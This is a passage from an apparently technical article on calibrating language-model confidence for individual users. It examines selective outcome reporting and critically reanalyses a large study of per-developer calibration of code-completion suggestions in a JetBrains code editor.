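The guarantee is that the confidences will be calibrated over the record as a whole. The algorithm chooses confidences so that new errors tend to offset old ones. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the algorithm doesn't predict anything about the next outcome.

The earlier user, whose answers at 0.8 confidence are 95% right on cooking and 65% right on tenancy law, might ask 100 questions about cooking and then 100 about tenancy law. If the confidence stayed at 0.8, her record would be perfectly calibrated at the end, even though the confidence was 0.15 too high throughout the second half. An online algorithm would probably change its confidence along the way, but the guarantee doesn't require it to, since the ECE at the end is zero without that change.

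The service could run a separate copy of the algorithm for each subject, so that overconfidence in one subject could not offset underconfidence in another. But with five subjects, a user's 500 answers become five streams of 100. The interval method's best bound on the ECE is then 0.14 for each stream, compared with 0.06 for all 500 answers together.

### Outcomes that never arrive

All of these guarantees require the outcome of every answer, and chat users rarely provide it. Many never find out whether an answer was right, and those who do have little reason to tell the service. If a user reports outcomes for 20% of the answers given at 0.8 confidence, and 80% of those answers were right, the model's accuracy over all its answers to her at that confidence could be anything from 16% to 96%.

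The missing outcomes would matter less if the reported ones were typical, but people probably complain about mistakes more readily than they confirm successes. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a user reports half of the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones. The share of right answers among her reports is

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 44%.

An algorithm that learned from these reports would lower a correct confidence of 0.80 to 0.44, and the new confidence would look calibrated on the reported outcomes. The service could correct for this if it knew both reporting rates, but it can't estimate them from the reports alone.

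Selective reporting can also defeat randomisation, which works only if the reported outcomes don't depend on the random draw. They can depend on it here, because a user sees the confidence before she decides whether to report. If she reports only wrong answers at 0.5 or above and right answers below 0.5, the service receives exactly Oakes's sequence. No forecaster who states a single number can be calibrated on that record, randomised or not. A forecaster that tries to be will settle near 0.5, even for a model that is right 80% of the time.

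A service can avoid much of this bias by choosing at random which answers to ask about, before anyone knows the outcome. If it asks about one answer in ten and the user always checks, the reported answers are a fair sample of her stream, but 500 answers then give only 50 outcomes. She may also ignore requests about answers that are hard to check, and those answers may be wrong more often. Some products can record a signal without asking. For example, a code editor can log whether a developer accepts a suggestion, but developers also accept code that later turns out to be wrong.

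## Per-developer calibration in a code editor

A code editor can log whether a developer accepts each suggestion, which gets around the shortage of reported outcomes. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) used such logs for a large test of per-user calibration in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for running and testing programs.) When they corrected the model's confidence separately for each developer, it predicted acceptance slightly better than a simple acceptance rate did. When they used a single correction for all developers, it did slightly worse than the acceptance rate. But they calculated the two results in different ways, and acceptance depends on a developer's habits as well as on the code.

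The logs cover 24.8 million suggestions on about 760,000 devices between January and July 2025, for code in Java, Python and Kotlin. All the suggestions came from Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model made by the code editor company JetBrains. Developers accepted 26% of the suggestions. The average device has only 33 suggestions, in about five sessions, so many developers have short records.

### From token probabilities to a personal correction

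A suggestion's confidence is the average probability that the model gave to its tokens. The outcome is 1 if the developer kept at least half of the suggestion and 0 otherwise. Developers accepted only part of a suggestion in 0.059% of the records, so in practice the outcome is whether they accepted the suggestion.

The general calibrator uses Platt scaling, with the same slope and shift for every developer. Koohestani and colleagues fitted it on about 20,000 examples of masked code rather than on logged acceptances.

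The per-person calibrator can start from the general one and then adapts to a single developer over a moving window:

1. Take the developer's k most recent suggestions.
2. Use the calibrator as it stood before those suggestions to predict whether she accepted them, and score the predictions.
3. Refit the slope and shift on her recent history, including these outcomes.
4. Move the window forward and repeat.

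Scoring comes before refitting, so no prediction uses its own outcome. Another version keeps a separate calibrator for each developer on each project. Neither version has a worst-case guarantee like those of the online methods.

### Small gains in skill

The Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how common acceptance is. The Brier skill score compares it with the score of a simple reference forecast:

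BSS = 1 − BS / BS_ref.

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one that does worse than the reference has a negative skill. For the general calibrator, the reference always forecasts 26% and has a Brier score of 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.192. The calibrator's score is 0.195, so its skill is slightly negative.

| Correction | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.301 | 0.300 | −0.558 |
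| General | 0.092 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
| Per person | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.020 |
| Per person and project | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.013 |

The general correction removed more than two thirds of the ECE, but a constant forecast of 26% would still have predicted acceptance slightly better. Separate calibrators for each programming language didn't help consistently: they lowered the ECE for Python from 0.096 to 0.083 but raised it for Java from 0.082 to 0.100.

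According to the paper's abstract, the general calibrator does not make confidence more reliable on average, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in ECE. Koohestani and colleagues presented a later version at a conference in July 2026. In its abstract, they make the narrower claim that the calibrator does not consistently make confidence more useful.

Even the per-person skill of 0.020 is small. A forecaster would have about that much skill if it correctly split suggestions into two equal groups, one with a 32% chance of acceptance and the other with 20%.

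The choice of confidence measure may be partly responsible. Suppose the model gives 19 of a suggestion's 20 tokens a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.30. The average is 0.95, but a single wrong token can break the code. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, compared five confidence measures on three code-repair and revision tasks with 14 models. The lowest token probability gave the best calibration. They also replaced the single Platt correction with several, chosen by the type of input. This helped most when models revised code in response to reviewers' comments, and less when they repaired bugs or security flaws.

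Koohestani and colleagues note that earlier studies found higher skill when the outcome was whether code passed its tests. But those results may depend on the test problems being easy. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o's stated confidence in individual lines, after Platt scaling, had a skill of 0.36 on HumanEval+, a fairly simple dataset, but only 0.03 on the more complex RepoCod-s.

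### Who benefits from a personal calibrator

Koohestani and colleagues divided developers, and combinations of developer and project, into three groups by the number of suggestions they had received:

| Activity | Skill, per person | Skill, per person and project |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.009 | −0.040 |
| Average | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| High | 0.024 | 0.012 |

More data helped in both columns. For little-used projects, the separate calibrators did worse than the reference, probably because they had too few outcomes to learn from.

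The paper gives conflicting advice for new users. It calls the general calibrator the most reliable option when data are scarce, but it also recommends starting without any calibration and switching to a personal calibrator later. Starting without calibration would leave new users with confidences that had an ECE of 0.301 in the logs, even though a correction with an ECE of 0.092 was available.

Per-person skill also varies widely between developers, with a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.107. If skill were normally distributed, about 43% of developers would have negative skill, meaning that the personal calibrator predicted their choices worse than the reference did. The true share may be lower, because a few very bad scores can pull down the average, and some of the spread is noise from short records.

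The paper doesn't state how many developers it evaluated, so the uncertainty of the averages is unknown. The difference of 0.015 between the most and least active groups would be about three standard errors with 1,000 developers in each group, but about one with 100.

### Why the general and personal figures are hard to compare

The general calibrator's ECE of 0.092 is calculated from all records pooled together, while the personal figures are averages over developers. Pooling can let opposite errors for different developers cancel, so 0.092 may understate how badly the general calibrator fits individuals.

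The personal figures have the opposite problem, because small samples inflate ECE. The paper doesn't give its window size, but with 100 suggestions spread evenly over five bins, noise alone would produce an ECE of around 0.07, about as high as the reported 0.066. Both problems make personal calibration look worse than it is.

Part of the general calibrator's error, however, came from fitting it to the wrong kind of data. Its ECE was 0.041 on the masked code used to fit it and 0.092 on the logs. If JetBrains replaced the confidence in each bin with the acceptance rate logged there, the Brier score would fall from 0.195 to about 0.187 or less, because the average squared gap in the logs is at least 0.092² = 0.0085. This gives a skill of about 0.03 without any personal data, compared with 0.020 for the per-person calibrator.

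Those two skill scores still use different references. For the personal calibrators, the reference starts at the overall acceptance rate and updates with each window of outcomes. That reference is usually harder to beat than a fixed forecast of 26%, so their skill score of 0.020 understates their improvement over the fixed forecast.

The updated reference also helps to explain where the improvement comes from. A Brier score of 0.166 and a skill of 0.020 imply that the reference scored roughly

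0.166 / (1 − 0.020) = 0.169.

A forecaster could have lowered the Brier score from 0.192 to about 0.169 just by tracking how often each developer accepted suggestions, without looking at the code or the model's confidence. (This is approximate because the paper averages the skill scores of individual developers.) Acceptance rates that varied between developers with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points would be enough to explain this drop. The personal calibrators lowered the score by only about another 0.003, and some of that may have come from learning a developer's acceptance rate faster than the reference did.

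Giving each developer equal weight probably explains little of the drop, because the average Brier score was similar for the least active developers (0.170) and the most active ones (0.164).

### Learning the developer instead of the model's reliability

Acceptance is an imperfect stand-in for correctness. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may reject correct code because she has thought of another solution, or accept incorrect code and fix it later.

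Suppose 60% of the suggestions that two developers receive are right. One is careful and has strong preferences about style, and the other accepts nearly everything:

| | Careful developer | Hasty developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right suggestions | 40% | 90% |
| Accepts wrong suggestions | 5% | 80% |
| Accepts overall | 26% | 86% |
| Accepted suggestions that are right | 92% | 63% |

A personal calibrator would learn an average confidence of 0.26 for the careful developer and 0.86 for the hasty one. Both numbers are calibrated for acceptance, but a suggestion has a 0.60 chance of being right for either developer. If the editor showed these numbers as a sign of reliability, the hasty developer would see the higher confidence, although he is the one who needs a warning. He might then check the code even less, and the extra acceptances would raise the calibrator's confidence for him further.

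Studies of programmers show that acceptance can be only loosely related to correctness. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), which covers JetBrains editors, cites earlier work finding that developers often accept a suggestion and put off checking it. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), one participant accepted a complete suggestion and then deleted more than half of it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) examined 71 cases in which students accepted a suggestion by typing it out, and in 53 of them the students changed the code immediately afterwards. A log that recorded only acceptances would count all of these as successes.

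A developer's history can also predict acceptance without any measure of the model's confidence. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Acceptance was more likely for developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference.

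Their predictor used these histories and the editor version, and its accuracy was 97.3%. The reported precision and recall imply that developers accepted only about 9.5% of suggestions in the test, so always predicting rejection would have been about 90.5% accurate. Without the developer-history features, accuracy fell to 90.3%. The editor version mattered about as much, possibly because it was related to the version of the underlying model.

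These results support the suspicion that personal calibration mostly learns about the developer, but they don't show that the predicted probabilities are calibrated. Jiang and colleagues cite the predictor's low cross-entropy, a score for probabilities, as evidence of better calibration. But their cross-entropy values change with the threshold for predicting acceptance, so the values must have been computed from the final accept-or-reject predictions rather than the probabilities.

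Learning a person's habits can be the right goal. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a language model to predict how satisfied a user is with each reply in a conversation. One of its corrections shifts all the predicted scores so that their average matches the user's past average. This makes sense because satisfaction is the user's own judgment. Similarly, an editor could predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion and use that to decide whether to interrupt them with it. But a developer who wants to know whether the code works needs the probability that it is correct.

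Measuring how long code survives would catch some mistakes that developers accept and later remove, but survival also depends on the project. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) predicts how long lines of code last before someone deletes them. Accounting for differences between projects raised its C-index, the share of pairs of lines that it ranks in the right order, from 0.587 to 0.676. In one project, developers had permanently deleted 61% of the lines studied, so a forecast based on the average project would overestimate how long its code lasts.

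The study suggests a simple adjustment based on the ratio of deleted to added lines in a project's history. An editor could calculate this ratio before showing its first suggestion, whereas Koohestani and colleagues' separate calibrators had to learn each project from new outcomes. This adjustment still needs a proper test, because the ratio matches the estimated differences between projects only imperfectly.

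### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would run four forecasters on the same suggestions, in the order in which developers received them:

1. A general calibrator, fitted on everyone's logged outcomes and updated as often as the personal ones.
2. The developer's own running acceptance rate, with no use of the model's confidence.
3. A calibrator with a common slope and a personal shift.
4. A calibrator with a personal slope and a personal shift.

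If the fully personal calibrator beat the general one but not the running acceptance rate, it would have learned only how often the developer accepts suggestions. If it also beat the calibrator with a common slope, the relation between confidence and acceptance would differ between developers.

All four need the same reference forecast and the same averaging method. An evaluator could report results averaged both over all suggestions and over developers. She should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole developers rather than individual suggestions, because one developer's outcomes are related. She should also report how many developers each correction makes worse off.

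The test would have to measure correctness separately from acceptance. An evaluator could draw suggestions at random, including rejected ones, and run tests on the code. If she checked only accepted suggestions, the developers' choices would determine the sample, and the hasty and careful developers would again look different even when the model was equally reliable for both. With enough checks per developer, she could find out whether a personal correction brings the confidence closer to the chance that the code works.

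Developers would also have to find such a signal useful. Koohestani and colleagues surveyed 153 professional developers about two designs that mark suggestions with colours instead of numbers. The developers gave both designs a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. When asked to choose, 76 preferred a signal in the panel for generated code, 55 preferred one in autocompletion, and 17 wanted neither. Developers interviewed earlier had asked to set the thresholds themselves. But if the corrected confidence only separates suggestions with a 32% chance of acceptance from those with a 20% chance, most thresholds would give nearly all suggestions the same colour.
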